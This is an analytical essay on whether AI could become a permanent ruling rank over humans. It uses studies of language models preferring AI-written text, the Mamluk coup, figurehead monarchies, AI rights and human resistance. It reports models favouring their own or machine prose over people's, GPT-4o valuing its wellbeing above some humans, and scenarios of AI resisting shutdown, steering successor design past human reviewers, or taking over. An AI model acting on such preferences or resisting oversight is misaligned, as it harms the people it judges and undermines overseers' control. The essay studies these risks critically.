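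A slight preference matters because a career involves many selections. Suppose that equal numbers of AI-written and human-written applications enter a contest with five rounds, and that 22% of the AI-written ones and 18% of the human-written ones advance in each round. The ratio of AI-written to human-written applications grows by a factor of 22/18 each time. After five rounds it is (22/18)⁵, or about 2.7, so only about 27% of the remaining applications are human-written.

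### A discrimination test for prose

AI–AI bias is the tendency of language models to prefer text written by language models over text written by people. The best-known test of it, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), adapted a method economists use to detect discrimination by employers. In one Swedish study, researchers sent out identical job applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names, so any consistent difference in the replies had to come from the names. Laurito and colleagues used two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a language model.

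The study used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a description written by a person, and language models wrote a competing one. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's text to a list of features, which the models turned into a new advertisement. For the papers, the models read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract of roughly the same length. For the films, the models had only the title and year, so their plot summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

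The same five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then saw the descriptions in pairs and recommended one product, paper or film from each pair. The AI-written text might simply have been better, so 13 human research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written each description. Laurito and colleagues reasoned that if the models chose AI-written text because it was better, the research assistants should have chosen it about as often.

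| Item and AI writer | Humans choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very wide for products, where the human assistants usually preferred the advertisement written by a person. It is narrower for papers and disappears for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the text. The human figures are rough because only six assistants judged each kind of item, and they were not real shoppers or scientists.

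Some models also tended to choose whichever text came first. Llama did so for 73% of products, and GPT-4 for 73% of films. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency could not favour human or AI text, but it could make a model look less biased than it was. For example, if a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, it will choose AI text only 58% of the time overall.

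A model might favour only its own writing, or machine writing in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this with the same data. On products, the models chose their own text over the human text 78.8% of the time, and other models' text over the human text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the rate was 1.9 percentage points higher for a model's own text, with a margin of error that includes zero. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question affects his business, but the data are public.

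People who write unaided are worse off if AI judges favor all AI-written prose than if each model favors only its own. A general preference puts them at a disadvantage against every rival who used AI, not just those who used the same model as the judge.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and studies of newer ones use different tasks. The current version of *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulates the review of scientific papers. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, papers by humans won 19% of their head-to-head comparisons with papers by AI. Human annotators checked the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, the check shows that AI reviewers can disagree sharply with people, but not how often they do.

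The evidence for fiction is mixed. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stories with no author's name attached. Human readers found the human and AI stories about equally good on most measures, while the AI judge consistently favoured the AI stories. But in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, 14 AI judges chose the AI text only about half the time when they did not know who had written it. AI judges therefore do not always prefer AI text, and a result about advertisements is weak evidence of how a model will judge a novel.

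### Screening résumés

Hiring affects people's rank more directly than shopping does. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, began with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were widely used. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest, leaving the person's education, experience and skills unchanged. The model then read the original summary and its own, without the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger one.

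Xu and colleagues measured bias as the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the human one. A score of zero means no preference, and 100 means the model always picks its own. After they adjusted for length, tone, vocabulary and other features of the writing, the five larger general-purpose models scored between 67 and 82. GPT-4o scored highest, at 82, which is equivalent to choosing its own summary 91 times out of 100. Smaller models scored much lower, and the smallest showed no significant preference for its own work.

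The adjustments cannot capture everything that makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people to compare some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summary even where these people thought the job seeker's was better. Most models also favoured their own version when they had only polished the original, though the effect was generally weaker.

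Models favoured their own summaries much less when the rival summary came from another model. GPT-4o even preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Relative to the human annotators' judgements, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. As in Żatuchin's analysis, the bias mainly disadvantaged people who wrote unaided.

To estimate the effect on interviews, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each of the five candidates in a run entered twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the model doing the screening. The model then shortlisted four of the ten résumés. Averaged over three models, résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields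 such as agriculture and the car trade.

In the simulation, every candidate competed against another with the same career. Real applicants differ in experience, so employers can compare more than their prose, and the advantage would probably be smaller in practice. It would matter most for jobs that attract hundreds of similar applicants.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model not to consider or guess whether a human or an AI had written the résumé. In the second, they took a majority vote among the original model and two small ones that showed little bias.

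| Bias against human summaries (0 = none) | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

Voting looks like the better remedy, but much of its effect could be noise. If the two extra voters tossed coins, they would outvote the large model a quarter of the time. This alone would halve the model's measured bias, from 82 to 41 for GPT-4o, but it would also halve its ability to pick the better candidate. An employer would need to check that the small models could recognise a good summary before relying on their votes.

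Competition might also correct the bias. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition, employers who discriminate turn away good workers and so lose out to employers who don't. Laurito and colleagues reply that discrimination can last in later economic models, which assume less perfect markets. Becker's argument also depends on some unbiased employers hiring the people whom others reject, but if most firms screen applicants with similar AI models, the same people could be rejected everywhere.

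### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

A manager must also decide whether to give a task to a person or a machine. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested how eight models from 2024 would choose. When they asked the models to rate their trust from 1 to 100, every model on average rated human experts higher than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points.

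The models behaved differently when they had to bet. Bo and colleagues showed them ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked them to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have backed each side equally often. But when the predictions were about students' performance, the models backed the algorithm about 70% of the time. On heart disease, they backed the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

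By January 2026, this bias had mostly faded. Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4, which were much better than the older models at backing the stronger predictor. The remaining preference for algorithms was small and of borderline statistical significance. But the newer models no longer said they trusted humans much more than algorithms, and they rated the algorithm higher more often than the older models had. An AI manager that judges by track record would treat people fairly in one sense, but it would still give their work to an algorithm wherever the algorithm had the better record.

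The older models' bets did not match what they said, which is a reason for caution about studies that ask models what they value. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how models trade one good against another, such as how many lives in one country they treat as equal to a given number in another. In these comparisons, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of many humans, including the average middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in the United States well below both.

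A system that acted on such values could put machines' interests before people's even in decisions unrelated to prose. But the rankings come from hypothetical comparisons, and GPT-4o is an old model. They also don't place AI above humanity as a whole, because some humans rank above some machines. They are better evidence that training can produce unintended values than that AI systems will side with one another.

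Models also tend to recommend AI as a field. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, courses, careers and start-ups. About 75% of the models' top-five lists included AI, usually in first place. Giving a job an AI-related title, with all other details the same, raised the models' salary estimate by about 10%. This bias favours people who work on AI over those who do not, so it could widen gaps between humans without placing machines above them.

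### Whether machines recognise rank

If AI systems also deferred to rank, they might help keep an existing hierarchy in place. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), Barkett adapted a 1972 experiment in which enlisted men in the US Air Force judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Those who believed their partner was an officer were more likely to adopt his answer, although military rank is irrelevant to the task.

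Barkett had two language models rate the same film review between 0 (completely negative) and 1 (completely positive). Barkett then showed each model its partner's rank and rating and let it change its own rating. A model counted as deferring if its rating moved towards its partner's. When two copies of GPT-4.1 nano were told they had equal standing, they deferred in 43% and 44% of trials. When the instructions made one a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the senior deferred in 24% of trials and the junior in 59%.

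This is weaker evidence that the models have a sense of rank than it looks. When Barkett ran a pilot that described the partners' credentials without saying who was in charge, the gap was only six points, too small to distinguish from chance. The large gap appeared only after the instructions stated whose judgement took precedence, so the models were mostly following instructions about how to weigh two opinions. A company could presumably use similar instructions to make AI systems defer to its human staff.

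Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and concluded that ability matters more than rank, but the results only partly support this. With equal rank, the weaker model deferred in 78% of trials and the stronger one in 76%, so the difference in ability produced no hierarchy. Both figures may be high because different models disagree more often than two copies of the same model, and so have more chances to defer. Making the stronger model senior cut its deferral rate to 37%, while making the weaker one senior gave it no real advantage. The experiment used only two OpenAI models and one simple task, and no humans took part.

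People's status does sometimes affect how models judge them. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites some studies in which AI reviewers favoured papers from elite universities and well-known authors, and others that found weak effects or none. Where this bias exists, AI judges would help preserve the existing human elite.

People may already rank machines. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an AI agent that Borges built and added to nine group chats with friends. Liv had a name, a picture and a phone number, and one friend called it "one of us". When someone brought Meta AI, the messaging company's standard assistant, into one of these chats, another member told it "you're excused, please leave", while Liv stayed in the group.

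Borges and Gill suggest that groups rank personalised agents above generic ones and defend that ranking. They acknowledge that this rests on one incident, recorded by the man who built the agent Liv and now sells similar ones. If the pattern is real, machines could gain standing through familiarity as well as competence. Liv ran on Claude, a model anyone could use, and the friends in the group valued it as a member. But they had ranked it above another machine, and none of them had to take its orders.

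### The gate tax

People can avoid much of the bias against human prose by having AI write for them. Laurito and colleagues call the price of this help a "gate tax", because people must pay it before an AI judge will properly consider them. The tax would fall hardest on those who can't afford the best models or don't know how to use them. Better models do seem to give a larger advantage. According to Żatuchin, the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, but GPT-3.5's only between 55% and 76%. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that the advantage in hiring also depends on which model an applicant uses, regardless of the applicant's quality.

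Applicants could keep paying the tax even after it stopped helping any of them. The first to use AI gains an advantage over the rest, but that advantage disappears once they all use it. Science may be moving in this direction. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites estimates that 17.5% of recent computer science abstracts and up to 17% of reviews at leading machine-learning conferences showed signs of AI writing.

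An order based on this tax would not be caste-like. In Berreman's account of caste, people cannot change rank by acquiring the right attributes, but anyone with a chatbot can acquire the one rewarded here in a minute. The evidence suggests the judges respond largely to style. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), nearly all of the six AI reviewers tested gave the same scientific papers higher scores when the wording was more confident, and people can write confidently without AI.

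Neither of two studies on authorship labels suggests that AI judges consistently favor machines over humans. *The human-authorship halo* found that AI judges chose AI-written text about 40% of the time when it was labeled as AI-written, and just over 60% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that the effect of labels varied with the judge and the document. Claude, for example, gave one text a higher score when the label named a rival company's model.

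The main divide is therefore between people who have AI help and people who do not. Laurito and colleagues describe a more speculative future in which that divide would shift. If the best models were available only to AI agents and the companies that owned them, ordinary people could not pay the gate tax at any price. AI agents might then trade mostly with one another, and people would gradually lose customers, capital and contacts. The preference for style would then separate humans from machines, but only because someone had restricted access to the models.

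People could also lose ground without any such restriction, in work where the text is the product. An accountant who uses an AI-written résumé summary to get an interview still does the accounts herself. A scientist who beats her rivals by letting AI write the whole paper, as in *LLM-REVal*, still gets the credit, but she is the author in name only.

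## What would make AI's rank permanent

An AI system that gets work because it writes or reasons better than people keeps its position only while it stays better. Customers can stop paying for it, and people can catch up. The lead becomes a caste-like order once the group on top can keep its rank without continuing to earn it. A group can do this if it controls who joins it, is favored by the law, commands the police and army, and prevents outsiders from rising.

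The Mamluks, slave soldiers who seized Egypt in 1250 and ruled it for 267 years, had most of these advantages. People who worry about AI takeover cite them as a precedent, because a dynasty bought foreigners, trained them for years to obey, and then lost the state to them. The popular version of the story contains several errors, and correcting them changes its implications for AI.

### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

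Dealers brought boys to Egypt, many of them Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and sold them to the sultan and his commanders. *A Turning Point in Mamluk History* (Levanoni 1995) reconstructs their training in the decades after 1250. The sultan had first pick. Boys of similar age trained together and moved through fixed stages from purchase to emancipation to the army, and an ambitious boy could get ahead only by passing through them. The training aimed above all to make the boys loyal to their master and to the others he had bought.

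The mamluks' loyalty was never certain. Al-Salih Ayyub was the sultan whose mamluks later took power. Most of his earlier mamluks had deserted him when he lost Damascus, shortly before he began to rule Egypt in 1240. Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*, finds it puzzling that he kept buying them.

Al-Salih died in November 1249, during a war against French crusaders. A few people close to him, including his widow Shajar al-Durr and the eunuch in charge of his mamluks, hid his death and sent for his son Turanshah. The new sultan joined the army in February 1250 and announced that he wanted to replace the men his father had relied on. On 3 May his father's mamluks killed him.

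At first the Mamluks ruled through other people. Shajar al-Durr held the throne for about three months, according to Levanoni's *Shajar al-Durr*. She then had to marry the commander Aybak, who took a royal title but put a six-year-old prince of the old dynasty beside him as nominal ruler. Official documents carried both names until the boy went to prison. After the Mongols destroyed the caliphate in Baghdad in 1258, Sultan Baybars re-established it in Cairo, which helped these former slaves present themselves as guardians of Islam.

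Lev disputes most of the popular story, in which al-Salih raised a thousand boys on an island in the Nile and this elite regiment won the decisive battle against the French before turning on his son. One chronicler mentions a thousand mamluks, but he is describing a purchase around 1230, and another source puts the number at 400 or 500. Two chroniclers who lived through the events don't connect the regiment with the island. The claim that it won the battle rests on one of them, who wanted to present the Mamluks as the dead sultan's true heirs.

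Lev thinks the Mamluk corps of the 1250s were small, fragmented groups of soldiers of fortune. If so, the coup may not have needed planning far in advance. The Mamluks were armed and about to lose their positions, they could get close to Turanshah, the man who threatened them, and nobody was strong enough to punish them afterwards. In that case, tests that looked for a hidden plot would have found nothing until Turanshah made his announcement, which makes the coup a worrying precedent for AI.

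The Mamluks went on to murder one another. Levanoni counts three rulers in ten years who each took power after the previous ruler was killed, but the next ruler was always another Mamluk. The army had replaced the ruling elite it once served, and the sultans who bought and trained the next generation of soldiers now came from its ranks.

In principle, only a man who had once been a slave could join the Mamluks. Islamic law forbids the enslavement of freeborn Muslims, so the rule excluded most Egyptians and the Mamluks' own sons. Rank depended on how a man had been made into a soldier, so the Mamluks resemble the order people imagine under AI more than a hereditary nobility does.

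In practice, the system often admitted mamluks' sons. One chronicler cited by Lev says that when a mamluk died, his son received the revenue from his land. Sultan Qalawun let the destitute sons of dead comrades join a less prestigious branch of the army. His own son, al-Nasir Muhammad, reigned three times although he "was never a mamluk himself", as *The Training of Mamluks* notes. Descendants of the founding regiment ruled for most of the fourteenth century, according to Linda Northrup's chapter *The Bahrī Mamlūk sultanate, 1250–1390*. Barquq's seizure of power in 1382 restored the non-dynastic system, according to Levanoni's *The mamlūks in Egypt and Syria* (2010), but his son also became sultan. Levanoni's *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate* (2009) traces scholars' disagreements about the regime to the Mamluks' own ambiguity about succession.

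The sultanate was therefore easier to inherit in practice than under the rules. The Mamluks still kept control of Egypt, because even a sultan who had never been a slave depended on an army of former slaves.

### Kings who lost power without a coup

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. He also points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They had land and political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. Some of them, however, did very well out of coal and city rents.

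The British monarchy shows how a ruler can formally keep a power but become unable to use it. Queen Anne, in 1708, was the last monarch to refuse assent to a bill passed by Parliament, and William IV, in 1834, was the last to dismiss a government. A king who did either today would probably cause a crisis that put his throne at risk. Parliament's side executed one king in 1649 and drove out another in 1688, but the last stages of the monarchy's loss of power needed no violence.

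Duvenaud expects politicians to lose power too, as they pass on the advice of AI systems. These politicians might represent voters better for a time. Voters who disliked the trend could elect candidates who promised to keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries would stop those candidates from keeping the promise. He fears that the human owners of an automated economy would become a "useless head of state", though he says he cannot rule out that they would collect a small income from it forever.

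The history of figurehead kings shows more clearly how people could lose the top rank than why the loss would last. Parliament restored the English monarchy in 1660, eleven years after abolishing it, because the people who could run the country without a king decided they wanted one. Humans who had become figureheads might likewise need the consent of the AI systems running things to regain their rank.

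### Where the comparisons fail

The Mamluks who ruled Egypt were human and needed food, so they shared some of their subjects' most basic interests. A sultan who ruined Egypt's farms would have starved his own cavalry. AI systems need electricity and computer chips, and a good supply of either does not guarantee that people survive.

The Mamluks also feared death, which made it dangerous for Turanshah to threaten them but gave rivals a way to deter them. An AI system running as thousands of copies might be indifferent to losing one, which would make it less likely to panic when threatened, but also harder to deter. It might still resist a shutdown of every copy if it had goals to pursue, for the reasons Carlsmith gives.

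Replacing a Mamluk took years, because a dealer had to find a boy abroad and someone had to train him. A company can copy a trained AI model as soon as it has the hardware to run it. Whoever controlled chips and power stations would therefore control the supply of AI systems, much as control of the slave trade meant control of the supply of new Mamluks. People control both chips and power stations today. The Mamluks also carried weapons from the start of their careers, whereas most AI systems have no access to weapons.

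European kings lost power to other people, and their subjects eventually gained from it. If humanity as a whole lost power to AI, no larger group of humans would receive what it had lost. Humans also could not leave the group that had lost power, as a king can by abdicating and living as a private citizen with the same rights as everyone else.

Egypt is also only one case of military slavery, which Northrup's chapter describes as prominent in nearly all Islamic societies for a thousand years. The slave soldiers did not always take the throne. The janissaries, the slave infantry of the Ottoman Empire, killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 but replaced him with a member of his family. Two centuries later, another sultan destroyed the corps.

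### AI that builds AI

AI systems that designed and trained their successors could control entry to their own rank, but only if they also decided which successors to build. A sultan could have others drill his slave soldiers and keep control as long as he decided whom to buy. Similarly, an AI company can automate its research while people still decide what to build.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. By these estimates, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without that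 help.

These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check all the reasoning. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

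Full recursive self-improvement is a continuing cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit unforeseen obstacles.

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

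| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Performance improved proportionally faster on the longer tasks, but the average combines very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but failed at about three-quarters of those involving writing the code that runs finished models.

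At OpenAI, people still make the decisions that matter most for control. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the tasks that agents worked on for four to eight hours and completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

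That supervision could weaken as the bank officer's did. Suppose a research director must approve each new model, but an earlier model designed it, wrote the tests and summarised the results. She could refuse, but she would need another AI system to find reasons to. Her company would keep control of entry as long as it could reject the proposed successor and build a different one without relying on the earlier model.

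An AI system would also have to get its successor to share its aims, which is the problem human developers face now. It might have little reason to help build a model that would replace it. But conflict between generations of AI would not necessarily return the top rank to people. The Mamluks, for example, kept control of Egypt for more than two centuries even as they killed one another.

### Property and the courts

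AI systems cannot currently own property, make contracts on their own behalf or sue anyone. When one causes harm, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

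Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that some AI systems should have these rights, mainly to protect people. They consider a capable system whose goals differ from those of its developers. The developers are free to switch it off or retrain it, so it has reason to resist before they can. The developers know this, so they have reason to act first. Both sides would do better if they left each other alone, but neither can trust the other to do so.

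The right to make contracts would give both humans and AI systems something to lose. They could begin with small trades and continue as long as each side kept its word. Contracts are worth little to a party that cannot keep what it is paid, so an AI system would also need the right to own property, and access to the courts if someone took or damaged it.

A simple calculation shows when this would work. Suppose that trade with people is worth 10 units a year to the system, and that it values each year's gain at 10% less than the year before. All its future trade is then worth

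10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / 0.1 = 100.

An AI would gain nothing from an attack with an expected value of 60. But if it came to need people less, and trade with them was worth only 4 units a year, all future trade would be worth 40 and the attack would be the better choice. The peace Salib and Goldstein describe therefore depends, as wages do, on people continuing to have something to sell.

The Mamluks offer some support for the argument. They already had freedom and influential positions when they killed Turanshah, so these rewards had not stopped them from turning on their ruler. But he had just threatened to replace them, and they might not have killed him if courts could have protected their positions.

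One objection is that the rights would help AI reach the top peacefully. AI systems that could own assets could slowly overtake human owners by saving more, as in the earlier example of ownership. Granting the rights would also be hard to reverse. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. If courts extended this protection to AI owners, a legislature that changed its mind would have to go through a lawsuit, in which the owners might well have better lawyers, and then buy the assets back.

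Critics also worry that a developer could blame an AI system for harm and leave the victims to sue something that owned almost nothing. A law could require AI systems to hold insurance or a minimum amount of money, but that would give them some property to make them liable.

Several US states, by contrast, have denied AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, through laws that also deny it to animals and natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also forbid AI systems to own property, run companies or marry.

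A ban on AI personhood doesn't stop AI from controlling property through a company. Corporations are already legal persons, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing US company law might let someone set up a firm with no human members, governed by software. Even a company with human shareholders can let an AI system make every decision. The state bans therefore do more to keep AI from owning property than from controlling it, and a later legislature could repeal them.

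### Who would enforce the order

A legal right protects its holder only as far as someone is willing to enforce it. The Mamluks could enforce their own rights because they were the army. AI systems today depend on human police and courts to protect the data centres where they run. If automated forces took over that work but still obeyed an elected government, people would keep the final say. AI would have full command of force only if humans could no longer make the machines stand down.

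Duvenaud thinks governments might turn against their citizens before then. Democracies can tolerate strikes and blocked roads because most people have jobs to go back to. If 30% or 40% of the population had no work and plenty of time to protest, perhaps with AI to help them organise, he believes states would have to restrict protest or collapse. They would also lose an economic reason to let people move freely. Wiblin objected that this makes citizens sound both powerful and powerless. Duvenaud replied that their effectiveness as activists would provoke the crackdown.

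The prediction is doubtful as it stands. Rich countries already have tens of millions of healthy retired people with free time, and few of them block roads. People who lost their jobs at 35 and expected never to find another might behave differently, but a government facing angry citizens can sometimes avoid both repression and collapse by offering them more money.

However, dependence on such payments could divide people. Duvenaud compares citizens competing for a fixed amount of state income to baby birds cheeping for food, since whatever one receives is lost to the others. Each group would benefit from arguing that another group's way of life deserved less. Similar rivalries sustain the graded inequality that Ambedkar described. Paying everyone the same amount would remove much of the reason to compete.

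### Ways up for people

People may accept a low rank more easily if their children could leave it. In rich countries, the usual way up is a good education followed by a well-paid job. In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman explain how that job can lead to the top.

Milanović and Gilman begin with the political theorist James Burnham, who predicted in 1941 that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. They argue that managers did rise, but by becoming capitalists themselves. This created a class of people rich in both wages and investments, a condition Milanović calls "homoploutia". About 30% of the top tenth of Americans by income, or 3% of the population, are also in the top tenth by both wages and capital income. In Mexico the equivalent share is below 1%, because the very rich there mostly don't work for a salary.

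A highly paid worker can build up capital within a single career. A lawyer who saves $30,000 a year for 30 years and earns 5% on it ends up with about $2 million, while a worker who can save $700 a year ends up with about $46,500. If AI did the lawyer's work for very little money, a law degree would no longer lead to a salary high enough to save that much. Families who had already built up capital this way would keep it, and those who hadn't would have to find another way to acquire it.

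In the United States, the route upward was narrowing before AI could have had much effect on it. The class rich in both wages and capital has grown since the early 1980s, while mobility between generations has fallen. These trends suggest that a route upward can help the people who take it first to pass on their advantages, though they do not prove that one trend caused the other. Burnham wrongly expected private property to disappear, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of this kind.

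The managers' rise is also a precedent for AI. Owners hired managers to run their businesses, and many of those managers became owners too. AI managers cannot do the same while state personhood laws bar AI from owning anything.

Even with perfect mobility among humans, people could not join a top rank made up of AI systems unless they became able to do what those systems do. Some technologists hope that brain implants, genetic enhancement or a closer merger with AI will make this possible. Existing implants help paralysed people to move a cursor or produce speech, but they don't take anyone beyond what other people can do. Genetically enhanced children would need time to grow up, and AI might go through twenty generations before they did.

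A faster connection between brain and computer might not remove the main limit. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits of information a second, though the senses take in vastly more. If they are right, someone with an implant could receive an AI system's conclusions instantly and still need hours to work out whether to trust them.

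Merging with AI could get around this limit only by moving much of the thinking out of the brain. The person could then keep up, but it would be less clear that a human had reached the top. Similarly, in the 1260s the Mamluks took children from the Christian village of Qara and trained them alongside Turkish boys. Some became commanders, but they could not have risen this way while remaining ordinary villagers.

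Who provided enhancement would also affect whether the top rank stayed open. If AI systems controlled the technology, they could choose whom to admit, as the Mamluks chose which boys to buy. If a public health service offered it to everyone, rank would no longer depend on what a person was born as, though people who refused it would be at a severe disadvantage. An expensive version that made people somewhat more capable, but not equal to AI, could create a middle rank. Having paid a great deal to rank above other humans, its members might defend the hierarchy.

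## What works against displacement

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks societies often correct themselves, because people notice what is happening to them and fight back. Forecasts of gradual disempowerment mostly assume that people put up with it, which he finds hard to believe. He objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse.

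The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and revolution, explain why they expect automated policing to defeat both, and spend much of their paper on remedies. But in their scenario opposition either fails or never forms, and Jedlička is right that organised opposition has changed outcomes before.

### How resistance could build

Jedlička argues that the response to AI, including any resistance, will depend on what people think it is doing to them. Such beliefs can matter even when they are wrong, just as a healthy bank can fail because its depositors think it is about to and withdraw their money. A clerk who loses her job in an ordinary recession may mistakenly blame AI, and if she does, she will vote accordingly.

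People who share the belief then have to organise. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won some limits on it in their contract. Jedlička expects more of this because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers of the 1810s. He also expects opposition to provoke a counter-movement of people whose salaries or shares depend on AI, and he imagines "AI-loyalists" facing "anti-AI radicals".

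Psychological reactions could lead people to support AI's rise or resist it. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. People who grew up with such companions might take AI's side. Others would feel reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away. For example, an employee might defy a competent AI manager because she resents being managed by AI.

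Institutions can make the result of a conflict last. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over the distance between the rails, and the gauge it chose became very hard to change once companies had laid the track. An early law requiring a human judge or doctor could similarly last because universities and insurers would adapt to it.

Countries would probably make different choices. Jedlička thinks the European Union's welfare and labour laws may help it absorb job losses with less conflict, while China's government can control both the use of AI and what people hear about it. The European example complicates his argument, because generous benefits could remove the anger that resistance depends on without restoring anyone's influence.

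Jedlička's main proposal is a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. A social singularity happens when people's expectation of that point grows strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology arrives. Forecasts of disempowerment could then prevent it. Jedlička accepts that such an upheaval might fail, and that a government that suppressed it could end up stronger. He gives no probability, and it would be hard to say how large a policy change must be to count as a social singularity.

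The timing would be hard to predict too. Jedlička refers to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds. In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one person will riot alone, another will join after one person has started, a third after two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, only the first person riots. The two crowds hold almost identical opinions, so a pollster could not tell them apart. A government with good enough surveillance might prevent a revolt by stopping a few people.

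### Acting before the leverage goes

Jedlička's historical examples show that anger alone is not enough to prevent displacement. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers wrecked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. As he acknowledges, neither movement had much lasting direct effect. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, AI could also deprive people of their strongest form of resistance, refusing to work.

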